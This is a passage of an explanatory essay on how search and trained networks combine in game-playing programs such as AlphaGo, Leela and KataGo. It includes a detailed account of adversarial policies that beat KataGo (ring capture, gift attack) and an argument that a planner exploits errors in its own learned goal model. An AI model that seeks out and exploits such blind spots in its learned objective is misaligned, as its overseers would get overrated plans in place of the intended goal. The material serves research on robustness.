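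AlphaZero does protect its king, because checkmate is an event inside the tree and the search can trace which moves lead to it. A variant of chess could give each side an extra piece. If a side's extra piece were captured, a program that plays to lose would choose that side's moves for the rest of the game. AlphaZero trained on this variant would learn to guard the piece, because positions without it would nearly always end in defeat. To an observer, it would seem to be resisting a change of goal. The search loop and the scoring would be the same as in the ordinary program. The only difference would be that the model included an event that changes what the player pursues.

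## How much of the play comes from search, and how much from the trained network

A trained program's strength comes partly from parts fitted to one goal and partly from the search that uses them. The simplest way to find out how much each contributes is to remove a part and measure how much worse the program plays. Some networks also play strong chess without a search program, and researchers have examined several of these to see whether they work out later moves internally.

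### AlphaGo with parts removed

AlphaGo combined a policy network, a value network and rollouts. Silver and colleagues switched these off in different combinations and ran a tournament between the resulting versions, giving each five seconds a move on the same machine.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Complete program | 2,890 |
| Without the value network | 2,416 |
| Without rollouts | 2,177 |
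| Without the policy network | 2,077 |
| Search with the value network only | 1,655 |
| Policy network only, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with rollouts only | 1,457 |

Search added 1,373 Elo points to the policy network. But the policy network also added 813 points to a search that already had the value network and rollouts, and a player with an 813-point advantage should win about 99 games in 100.

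The size of this second gain seems odd, because AlphaGo's policy network had only learned to predict which move a strong human player would make. The value network and the rollouts estimate how likely each move is to win, which seems to be all that a maximiser needs.

The trained network probably helps by saving time. With 250 legal moves in a position, looking at every line two moves deep takes 62,500 evaluations. A search that keeps only the five most promising moves each time could look six moves deep with 5⁶ = 15,625 evaluations, which is a large advantage when the program has only five seconds to think.

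Some moves are worth searching even though they look unlikely to win. Sacrifices, for example, usually fail but are occasionally decisive. A value network might score all such moves as poor, while a policy network trained on games in which strong players chose them would direct some of the search to them.

The policy may also protect the search from the value network's errors. A search that considers every move will find some that the value network overrates, and the policy steers it away from moves that no strong player would consider. Hamrick and colleagues' test supports this, since MuZero's search collapsed without a prior.

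Each of these answers depends on limited time or imperfect estimates, so none implies that maximising is a bad way to choose moves. The tests cannot distinguish between them, because every version had the same five seconds and nobody tried giving the versions without a policy network many times more hardware. Those versions still had some guidance from a much simpler move predictor that used small patterns of stones.

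Two other results from the same work show that a policy that plays better on its own can be less useful in a search. AlphaGo's search worked better with the policy network trained on human games than with the one trained by self-play, even though the self-play network won more than 80 per cent of the games between them without search. A larger network, which averaged its predictions over all eight rotations and reflections of the board, won 69 per cent of its games against AlphaGo's own policy network when neither used search. Inside the search it won only 5 per cent, because each prediction took 55 milliseconds instead of 5.

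### AlphaGo Zero without its search

In a later tournament, also with five seconds a move, Silver and colleagues included a player that chose whichever move AlphaGo Zero's network gave the highest probability. It was rated 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the complete program. Taken literally, the gap of 2,130 points means that the raw network would win about one game in 200,000. That rate is too low to measure directly, so the figure relies on results against players of intermediate strength.

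The raw network was still only 89 Elo points behind the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui, which searched with 176 graphics processors. With one pass per move, the newer network therefore played nearly as well as the older networks did with a large search, though it had learned from searches during training.

Better networks also made the complete program stronger. DeepMind trained four network designs on the same self-play games and tested each with AlphaGo Zero's search. Replacing the older type of network with a residual one, in which each block of layers adds its result to its input, gained more than 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks gained about 600 more. The merged network was slightly less accurate at predicting moves but estimated values better. Silver and colleagues thought the gain came partly from saved computation, but more from training one shared representation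 to serve both purposes.

### Chess networks that play without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind tested how strong a chess network could become without searching during play. They had Stockfish 16 score every legal move in every position from 10 million human games on the website Lichess, spending 50 milliseconds on each move. This gave 15.3 billion scores and took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing on one machine. They then trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to predict the scores. The largest, with 270 million parameters, plays the legal move with the highest predicted score.

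In Millidge's terms, this is amortised optimisation on a very large scale, with Stockfish doing the search beforehand. Memorising games would not have been enough, because almost every chess game soon reaches positions that no earlier game contained.

The network reached a rating of 2,895 in blitz (fast) games against people on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Its rating against other programs on the site was only 2,299, so its rating against people does not place it near the best engines. In the researchers' own tournament, the network was rated 2,299, while the version of Stockfish that had supplied the training scores, using 50 milliseconds a move, was rated 2,711. The network had learned to approximate Stockfish's search well, but not completely.

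The same tournament included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero with and without search. Without search, a network can either choose the move its policy ranks first or evaluate the position after each legal move and choose the move that leads to the best one.

| Program | Policy alone | Value after one move | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 | 2,418 | 2,858 |

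Search added 693 rating points to AlphaZero's policy and 566 to Leela's. But Leela's network, used with only a one-move lookahead, came within 52 points of AlphaZero with 400 simulations. So a better network can replace a good deal of search, although all of these networks had learned from the results of searches.

Leela's developers have continued to improve their networks. *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) reported that their newest networks solved more hard chess puzzles without search than the 270-million-parameter model did. Later that year, *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) reported a network with a rating of 2,347 from its policy alone, using a thirtieth of the larger model's computation per move. The main improvement was a better way of representing how squares relate to each other.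 For example, opposite corners of a chessboard are far apart, but a bishop can cross between them in one move.

The newest version, from *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), has 191 million parameters. It reached a rating of 2,374 from its policy alone and 2,466 by evaluating the position after each legal move, compared with 2,299 for the 270-million-parameter model. It also beat an older Leela network of similar size by 278 points when both played from their policies alone, and the improvement was still more than 100 points with Leela's full search. The smaller gap is roughly what one would expect if search corrects some of a weaker network's mistakes, though rating gaps also tend to shrink among very strong programs because they draw more games. With the new type of network, Leela beat Stockfish in the final of one knockout tournament and won two other events that included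 Stockfish.

### Evidence of look-ahead inside the network

A network that plays without search may still do something like search internally. It could choose a move by recognizing patterns in the current position, or it could look ahead by representing later moves and using them to choose the current one. Its rating alone is not enough to tell which it does.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested whether one of Leela's policy networks had learned to look ahead. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It keeps a separate list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares. Its attention heads copy information between squares, so researchers can examine what the network stores for a particular square and where that information goes.

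"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" used puzzles that Leela's network solved and a smaller version did not, because these were the most likely to need look-ahead. This left about 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles. In one of them, White's knight move to g6 makes sense only because Black has to take the knight with a pawn, which lets White's rook give checkmate on h4.

The first experiment used activation patching, a way of testing whether a particular piece of stored information affects the output:

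1. Run the network on the puzzle and record the probability it gives to the correct move.
2. Make a small change to the board, such as adding or removing one piece, that alters the network's choice but hardly affects the weaker network.
3. Run the network on the changed board and save its activations.
4. Run the original puzzle again, but replace the activations on one square at one layer with the saved ones.
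5. Measure how far the probability of the correct move falls.

In the middle layers, the square where the player's next move would land (h4 in the example) mattered far more than almost any other. Patching it at layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Excluding the changed square and the square where the present move lands, patching the most sensitive other square reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

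The researchers also found an attention head that often carried information from the square of the next move back to the square of the current one. Each head has 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Setting the single weight between these two squares to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a larger effect than removing the other 4,095 together. Other heads follow the moves of a particular piece, such as a knight or a rook. When the researchers stopped those heads from carrying information away from the square of the next move, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles they tested.

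A probe, a small model trained to read a fact from a network's activations, identified the player's best move after the opponent's reply with 92 per cent accuracy on the trained network. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a network with random weights, so most of the information must have come from the trained network.

The patching and attention-blocking experiments are better evidence than the probe, because they show that the output depends on the information. The results cover only difficult puzzles that the network solves. In 83 per cent of these puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues also did not test whether the network compares several lines of play, which is what people normally mean by search.

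Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to later moves and alternative lines. The network held some information about the fifth and seventh moves of a line, counting both players' moves, although the probe could read the seventh only poorly. In a set of 609 puzzles with an alternative solution, damaging the information about one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests that it represents more than one line. The mechanism also varied with the type of position. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues had found was most important when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and no single head stood out in puzzles where the opponent replied on another square.

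In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) approximated every layer of a newer Leela network with simpler parts that are easier to interpret, such as one that responds to the squares a bishop can reach. They traced which parts raised the probability of each candidate move and found that the network processed different candidates largely in parallel.

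In the main example from Lin and colleagues, White could give checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave that move a probability of 28.8 per cent and gave a pawn capture 35.8 per cent. Lin and colleagues traced the low figure for checkmate to parts of the network that put too much weight on defending White's pawn on g2. A conventional search would have found the checkmate by looking one move ahead, because the rules count that position as a win. The network has no such rule, so its estimate for another move can be higher than its estimate for checkmate.

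### Plans in networks that play Sokoban

The clearest evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes onto marked squares and a wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a network that keeps a memory from one step to the next. The network contains a representation of its plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead, and changing this representation changes those actions. The plan becomes longer and better over the first few steps of a level. The network sometimes walks in circles at the start, which gives it more time to compute, and the researchers showed that training rewards this.

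In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the network's method. Some of the network's memory consists of maps of the board, each for one direction of movement. A high value at a square means a box on that square will go in that direction. The network extends these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the marked squares, and puts negative values at obstacles. The weights that extend a path encode how each action changes a position, which amounts to part of a learned model of the game.

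This network had no built-in planner or model and learned by trial and error from reward alone, so training can produce planning that no programmer wrote. It formed much of its plan by working backward from where the boxes must go, whereas AlphaZero searches forward.

### Solutions that the network finds but does not play

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (since revised), found that Leela's policy network often looks ahead and finds a winning line but does not play its first move. They studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues and read off a set of move probabilities after each layer, as though the later layers contributed nothing. Players built from the middle layers had ratings of about 1,000, and most of the improvement to the full network's 2,268 came in the last few layers.

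In some puzzles, a middle layer ranked the solution first and the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. After filtering the puzzles much as Jenner and colleagues had, they were left with 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved. The forgotten solutions were mostly checks or captures, and 87 per cent of the lines involved a sacrifice. In 68 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the network played a quiet move instead.

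Look-ahead still seemed to work in these positions. Patching the square of the player's next move lowered the probability of the solution, and a probe could read that move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. In 97.0 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, the network's value head, which predicts the result of the game, gave a better chance of winning after the solution than after the move the policy chose.

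A network trained to imitate search might behave this way if the search had favoured the quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the self-play search on the forgotten puzzles with the settings used in training. On average, the search gave 93.1 per cent of its visits to the solution, so training on these positions would have rewarded it. The network had probably never been trained on these positions and was applying a pattern that works in ordinary games, where sacrifices are usually bad.

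They tested this explanation by steering the network. Using ordinary positions, they found the direction in its activations that made it give more weight to reducing the opponent's threats. They then pushed the activations the opposite way in a late layer, and the network solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

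This is good evidence that a preference for safe moves causes many of the failures, but weaker evidence that the network already had each solution and suppressed it, because the same steering also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles tend to reward aggressive play, so making the network more aggressive would help with some of them anyway.

The complete engine recovers these solutions given enough search time. It took longer with the final layer's policy than with the previous layer's, because the search started with a lower prior on the right move. The final layer helped on puzzles that the network already solved.

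### When the policy and the value disagree

An earlier study found a similar split in small copies of AlphaZero. AlphaZero's training loss does not reward the policy and the value for agreeing. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, measured the disagreement by turning the values into a second policy. If v(a) is the value of the position after move a, from the point of view of the player moving, the second policy gives that move the probability

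π_v(a) = e^{v(a)} / Σ_b e^{v(b)}

The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π_p, π_v), where π_p is the program's ordinary policy. Suppose that a position has two legal moves and the value network scores them +1 and −1. Then π_v gives them 0.88 and 0.12. If the ordinary policy gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the divergence is

0.1 ln(0.1/0.88) + 0.9 ln(0.9/0.12) ≈ 1.6

The measure is flawed because a policy that gave the better move a probability of 1 would match the value network's ranking perfectly and still score about 0.13.

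In noughts and crosses, where a computer can check every position, AlphaZero with search soon played perfectly. Its value network still made large errors, sometimes confidently predicting a loss in a winning position. The errors were worst in positions it had rarely or never seen in training. In many of these positions the policy still chose the winning move, the reverse of what Sandmann and colleagues later found in Leela. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), a thesis that includes a version of the study, adds that the policy network played imperfectly without search.

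The researchers then looked for similar failures in larger games by making AlphaZero play the move its search ranked lowest. They found more than 10,000 badly misjudged endgame positions in noughts and crosses on a 4×4 board, and more than 50,000 in Connect Four. The average divergence on the 4×4 board was 1.41, close to that in the example above. These results show that a program can play well while its policy and value contradict each other, but not how often the problem arises in normal play, because Grupen and colleagues sought out bad positions and kept only those with large errors.

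Grupen and colleagues reduced the disagreement between the policy and value outputs in two ways. They sometimes chose training moves from the values instead of the search, and they added rotated or reflected positions for which the value predictions differed most. Together these changes cut the disagreement in the 4×4 game by 76 per cent. Without them, it can persist because the search uses both outputs and corrects many of their errors before the program moves.

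### Why look-ahead is not the same as a stored goal

Look-ahead gives information about what may happen later, and a goal determines which of those possibilities counts as better. The two are easy to distinguish in AlphaZero's search. Researchers have found representations of later moves in Leela's policy network, but these experiments do not identify a separate quantity that makes one line better than another.

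The network could represent later moves without comparing outcomes. It was trained to predict which moves a search would visit, and to predict this well in a position with a sacrifice, it needs to represent the moves that follow. The probe results fit this explanation as well as they fit an internal search for a win, particularly since the puzzles had a single best line and the network had solved them. Cruz's evidence that the network considers alternative lines makes an internal comparison more plausible, but the network might compare them by how closely they resemble lines that the training searches favoured, rather than by their outcomes.

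A more direct test would be to find the part of the network that marks a line as winning, reverse it, and see whether the network then chooses losing lines. Of these experiments, the steering by Sandmann and colleagues comes closest, but it changed how the network weighed threats and safety, much as changing the weights in Shannon's formula would change a machine's style of play.

Part of the Sokoban network's goal is visible on the board. If the marked squares are in different places, the network can plan paths to them without retraining. But its tendency to push boxes towards those squares comes from training, so a player who wanted the boxes kept away from them would need a different network or a way to alter this one.

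The forgotten puzzles also show that a network's look-ahead need not determine its move. The network represented the winning line, and its value head usually rated the solution above the move it played, but a learned preference for safety determined its choice. A wrapper mind's outermost process would use look-ahead to serve its goal, but this network has no such process. In the complete engine, the search fills that role by trying the sacrifice and comparing the positions that follow.

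## What search does with an evaluator's mistakes

In Leela's forgotten puzzles, search corrected the network's mistake. Search can also make an evaluator's mistakes more harmful. It compares many scores and acts on the highest, which may be high because the position is good or because the evaluator overrated it.

### The horizon effect

A program that stops searching at a fixed depth can score a postponed loss as if it had been avoided. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world correspondence chess champion, named this the horizon effect in 1973.

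Suppose a program playing White looks exactly four ply ahead. White's bishop is trapped, and Black's king can capture it in two moves whatever White does. If White plays ordinary moves, the capture comes at the fourth ply and the score is −3. But White can push a pawn that attacks Black's rook, and Black has to use a move to capture the pawn. The king now can't take the bishop until the sixth ply, so the search ends with the bishop still on the board and a score of −1.

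The program therefore gives up the pawn. On its next turn it compares −2 for another push with −4 for an ordinary move, and gives up a second pawn. Once it has no more pushes of this kind, it also loses the bishop, leaving it 5 points down when it could have lost only 3.

Shannon's rule of continuing the search until the position is quiet does not fix this. Two pushes in a row use up the four ply and leave a position with no capture pending and a score of −2, which is still better than −3. Deep Blue's extra depth on forcing lines moved the horizon further away but could not remove it.

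The evaluation in this example counts the pieces correctly, but its score of −1 is wrong only as a forecast. The program chose the line because of that error.

### Why the best score is usually too high

The same thing happens with errors that have no pattern at all. Suppose that ten moves are equally good, and that the evaluator's error on each is random, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on a bell-shaped (normal) curve. Each score is right on average. But there is an 82 per cent chance that at least one of the ten is more than 1 point too high, and the program picks the highest. The more moves it compares, the larger the average error in the winning score:

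| Equally good moves compared | Average error in the top score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

If the moves really are equally good, the errors distort only the program's estimate of how well it is doing. When the moves differ, the errors can also make it choose a worse one. If the moves' true values also have a standard deviation of 1, the top score among ten moves averages 2.18, of which half is real and half is error. The program gains 1.09 on average over a random choice, while a perfect evaluator would gain 1.54. If the errors have a standard deviation of 3, the top score averages 4.87, of which only 0.49 is real.

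Errors do more damage when they are larger for some moves than for others. Suppose a program picks the highest-scoring of ten moves, five familiar ones scored with errors of standard deviation 0.5 and five unfamiliar ones scored with errors of standard deviation 2. If all ten are equally good, it picks an unfamiliar move about nine times in ten. If every familiar move is one point better than the unfamiliar ones, it still picks an unfamiliar move about seven times in ten. A policy prior helps partly by keeping unfamiliar moves out of the comparison.

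### Trees in which deeper search chooses worse

In a minimax search, scores that are too low or too high both cause trouble, and the errors pass up the tree. Dana Nau's *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980) proved that for an infinite class of trees, looking deeper does not give better decisions, though programmers had long assumed it would despite such errors.

In these trees, every position is a forced win for one player or the other, and wherever the choice of move matters, there are m correct moves and n wrong ones. The evaluator's errors are independent and equally likely everywhere. For almost every such evaluator, and for all but finitely many values of m and n, the chance of a correct decision approaches m/(m + n) as the search gets deeper, which is the chance of picking a correct move at random.

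The cause is ties. Nau (1983), in *Pathology on Game Trees Revisited, and an Alternative to Minimaxing*, uses a recurrence that shows how they arise. Take a tree with two moves in every position and an evaluator that returns only "high" or "low". If a position at the bottom has a chance x of scoring high, then one layer up, where a player picks the higher of two scores, the chance is 1 − (1 − x)². In the next layer, where the opponent picks the lower of two, the program squares that figure. Starting from x = 0.5, the chance goes

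0.5 → 0.75 → 0.56 → 0.81 → 0.65 → …

and after ten layers it is 0.98. Starting from 0.3, it is 0.015 after ten layers. The dividing line is about 0.382. On either side of it, nearly all the moves at the top of a deep search end up with the same score, and the program has to choose among them at random. The dividing line falls towards 0 as the number of moves per position grows, so an evaluator that returns its highest score even occasionally will produce ties if there are enough moves.

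Nau tested the idea on two versions of a simple game. Players take turns cutting a board into strips and keeping one strip, until a single square remains and its mark determines the winner. In the first version, the marks are random and independent. In the second, each cut adds or subtracts a point at random, and a square's mark depends on the total from the cuts leading to it, so neighbouring positions tend to be about equally strong. The evaluator scores a position by the share of its squares that are favourable. The table gives the share of correct choices between a winning and a losing move in games of seven cuts, with five strips per cut.

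| Search depth (ply) | Independent marks | Similar neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.4% | 96.9% |
| 2 | 56.6% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 55.9% | 99.2% |
| 4 | 55.5% | 99.6% |
| 5 | 53.8% | 99.8% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% |

When the marks were independent, each extra ply of search made the program's choices closer to random, until the search came within one cut of the end of the game and its scores became exact.

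Chess is much more like the second game. One move changes little on the board, so different moves usually lead to positions of similar strength. Chess games can also end early. According to Nau, Judea Pearl showed that in one class of games, deeper search helps only if the evaluator's error falls by more than half at each extra level, but that this problem disappears once some lines end at random points.

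*When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) brought these explanations together thirty years after the first proof. According to Nguyen and Ramanujan's summary, the problem is worst in games with many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and an evaluator that returns few distinct values. Chess has many legal moves, but its neighbouring positions are alike and its evaluators return finely graded scores, which helps it avoid the problem. Even so, Nau and colleagues found cases in which deeper search hurt in chess endgames, the board game kalah and the 8-puzzle (a sliding-tile puzzle).

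Monte Carlo tree search can fail in a similar way, for a different reason. Nguyen and Ramanujan studied artificial games in which every position is won or lost. In the harshest of these games, only one move from a won position keeps the win. If such a game has two moves per position, 75 per cent of the positions two ply below a player's won position are still won for that player, compared with 50 per cent below a lost one. Six ply below, the figures are 67 and 66 per cent. A search that spread its visits evenly and averaged the results would find almost no difference between a winning and a losing move, even with a perfect evaluator.

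Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that the standard version of the search behaves this way in the harshest games if the constant c, which scales its bonus for neglected moves, is at least √(N³/(2 log N)) for a search of N positions. For N = 100 that is about 330, while the constant in AlphaZero's slightly different rule starts at 1.25, so the theorem covers a search that hardly uses its own results. They also report the effect in experiments under a wide range of conditions, and found that harsh positions are common in chess. In 40 to 50 per cent of the positions they sampled, more than nine in ten of the alternatives to the best move changed which side was winning, according to Stockfish.

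### Attacks on KataGo

In these artificial games the errors occur at random positions, but in a real game an opponent can look for them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes programs trained solely to beat KataGo, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero and the strongest Go program available to the public.

The attacker learned much as AlphaZero does, but played its training games against frozen copies of KataGo. When its search reached KataGo's turn, it took the reply from KataGo's own network. It first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally later ones that searched more.

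The first attacker was trained with 0.13 per cent as much compute as KataGo, and it won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

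They trained a second attacker against this repaired version, using about 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's training. In Go, a connected group of stones is captured when the opponent fills the last empty point next to it. The second attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stays above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

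This attacker loses to amateur Go players, but its method is simple enough for a person to learn. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then won more than 90 per cent of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The method worked even when the bot started with nine free stones, an advantage that would make a human professional practically certain to win.

KataGo's developer began training it on ring positions in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked the later versions and tried two further defences. One alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. The other used a transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. The table gives the attackers' win rates. Visits are the number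 of simulations KataGo runs per move. The first five rows come from Wang and colleagues and the others from Tseng and colleagues.

| KataGo version | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022, undefended | Ring | 1 million | 82% |
| 2022, undefended | Ring | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
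| May 2023, trained on ring positions | Ring, retrained | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023, more such training | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| December 2023, more such training | Ring, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, more still | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | Ring, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

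Some of these figures come from few games. The two longest searches of the 2022 version played 50 games each, and the 17.5 per cent figure comes from 40. Still, Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

In the gift attack, which involves no ring, KataGo gives away two stones, apparently expecting to capture one back, but the recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. KataGo's developer, commenting under *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of the second study, describes this as a blind spot only two or three moves deep and not a horizon effect. The network's predictions in these positions do not change when the repetition rule changes. The rule almost never matters, so the network probably learned to ignore it.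 Because the fault is so shallow, search corrects it more easily than the ring fault.

The developer attributes KataGo's mistakes with rings to too little practice, because such groups are rare in self-play and vary enormously in size, shape and surroundings. A comment in *Go has been un-solved*, another online discussion, suggests that the network may count liberties by passing totals from stone to stone. On a ring, the totals would go round and the network would count the same liberties two or three times. A correct method would take up more of the network and bring little benefit while large rings are so rare in training. Some people had blamed convolutional networks in particular, but the transformer's defeat is evidence against that.

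These errors also explain why more search helps so slowly. Averaging cancels errors that differ from one position to the next, but every position containing the ring shares the same error. KataGo also uses its own network to choose the attacker's replies, and because that network evaluates the ring as safe, few simulations follow the capture to the end.

### The planner as an adversary

Millidge argues that an agent's planner can exploit the agent's own mistakes, as these attackers exploited KataGo's. Outside games, an agent would have to learn its utility function from examples. Its planner then looks for the plan that scores highest. Often the easiest way to a high score is a strange plan that the learned function overrates, and the planner will choose it over one that achieves the goal. A planner can exploit errors in a learned world model in the same way, even if the goal is exact.

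Millidge concludes that an agent can optimise usefully only as far as its goal model is accurate. If the planner optimises further, its plans fit the noise in the model. Millidge expects this to produce incoherent behaviour rather than competent pursuit of an alien goal.

A small calculation shows how such a limit can arise. Suppose the true values of plans have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator scores every plan exactly, except for one in a thousand that is worth 0 but gets a score of 10. The planner picks the plan with the highest score.

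| Plans compared | Average true value of the choice |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 |

Millidge's limit applies to evaluators with rare, large errors. More search helps until the planner is likely to come across one of these errors, and after that it destroys the benefit. KataGo turned out to have errors of this kind. With the bell-shaped errors of the earlier example, a longer search inflates the top score more and more, but the true value of the choice keeps rising slowly.

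In other respects the Go evidence fits the claim less well. The attackers' win rates fell as KataGo searched longer, so its own search did not make matters worse. KataGo searches with the exact rules of Go, so a long enough line reaches a real capture or final score, which overrides the network's estimate. An agent with a learned goal and a learned model has no such check. MuZero is closer to that case, and its results in Breakout and Ms. Pacman got worse once its search reached thousands of simulations.

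Finding the errors also took an outside opponent. In ordinary games KataGo rarely meets a large ring, and nothing in particular steers its search towards one. The attacker had an incentive to create them, because every misjudged ring won it a game, and it could run KataGo's network as often as it liked. A planner has the same access to its own goal model and the same incentive, since an overrated plan gets a high score. In the comparison with Millidge's agent, the planner therefore corresponds to the attacker, and the goal model to KataGo. On that reading, the experiments show that even an evaluator behind vastly superhuman play can contain errors that an optimiser will find using a fraction of the compute used to train it.

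They also offer some support for Millidge's prediction of incoherence. The policy and value outputs of KataGo's network share the blind spot for the gift, so KataGo chooses bad moves in the positions it misjudges, and it loses. But it plays well in the rest of the game, so the incoherence is confined to those positions.

Ordinary training did not shrink these errors in KataGo. The 2022 network had trained on more than 15,000 GPU-days of self-play and on average played far beyond human level, but self-play seldom produced the positions it misjudged. Training aimed at those positions worked much better. After a small share of self-play games began from ring positions, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version using only 32 visits.

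But each defence held only until someone trained a new attacker. In the nine-round experiment, the final version of KataGo beat all the earlier attackers. The last attacker, trained with 26 per cent as much computation as the defender, still won 42 per cent of its games at 65,536 visits. Another attacker, trained separately with less than 5 per cent as much computation as the defender, won 81 per cent at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

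Defensive training did increase the computation needed to attack KataGo. Wang and colleagues think that much more of it might eventually make exploiting KataGo take too much computation to be practical, and Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might close the gap in its defences. The bottleneck is finding the attacks, which took 18 times as much computation in the nine-round experiment as learning to resist them.

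Later work has improved the networks but has not shown that they can resist new attacks. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, mixed convolutional and transformer layers, and the chance that their network would fall for the ring attack dropped from 70 to 24 per cent over 24 recorded games. Recorded games are an easier test than new attacks, because earlier defences also stopped known attacks and then failed against new ones. KataGo switched its self-play to transformer networks in August 2026, after its training run had produced more than 100 million games. Its published ratings come from games between KataGo networks, which would not reveal a weakness that only a specially trained opponent exploits.

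In the small calculation, if training makes the blind spots ten times rarer, a planner comparing 1,000 plans gets an average true value of 2.93 instead of 1.19. With 10,000 plans, the average falls back to 1.42. Each tenfold reduction in errors lets the planner search about ten times as many plans before the blind spots dominate its choices, so whether training is enough depends on whether the goal model improves as fast as the search that relies on it.

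## The same design outside board games

KataGo's network can misjudge a position badly, but a search that reaches the end of the game gets the exact result from the rules. Board games supply this and several other advantages for free:

- *Exact rules or cheap experience.* AlphaZero can work out exactly what follows from any move. MuZero learns a model instead, which is practical because it can play as many games as it needs.
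- *Full information.* Both players see the whole board.
- *Few possible moves.* A typical position has about 35 in chess and 250 in Go.
- *A short episode with a clear result.* A game usually ends within a few hundred moves, and the rules determine who won.
- *Unlimited repetition.* A lost game costs only computing time, and AlphaZero played 44 million games to learn chess.

How well AlphaZero's design works on another task depends largely on how many of these the task has, and on what engineers can use in place of the rest.

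### Problems that a computer can check

In parts of mathematics and programming, a good answer is hard to find but easy for a computer to check. DeepMind turned three such problems into games for one player:

- AlphaTensor looks for ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) with fewer multiplications, as Fawzi, Balog and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning*, describe.
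- AlphaDev builds short programs that sort numbers, the subject of *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* by Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023).
- AlphaProof looks for proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) report on it in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*.

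| | AlphaTensor | AlphaDev | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|---|
| A move | Subtract one simple term from a table of numbers | Add one processor instruction | Apply one proof step, written as text |
| Model | Exact arithmetic | The unfinished program, run on test inputs | Lean itself |
| Score | Learned estimate of the moves still needed | Learned estimates of correctness and running time | Learned estimate of the proof steps still needed |
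| Search | Monte Carlo tree search over a sample of moves | Monte Carlo tree search | Tree search over a sample of steps |

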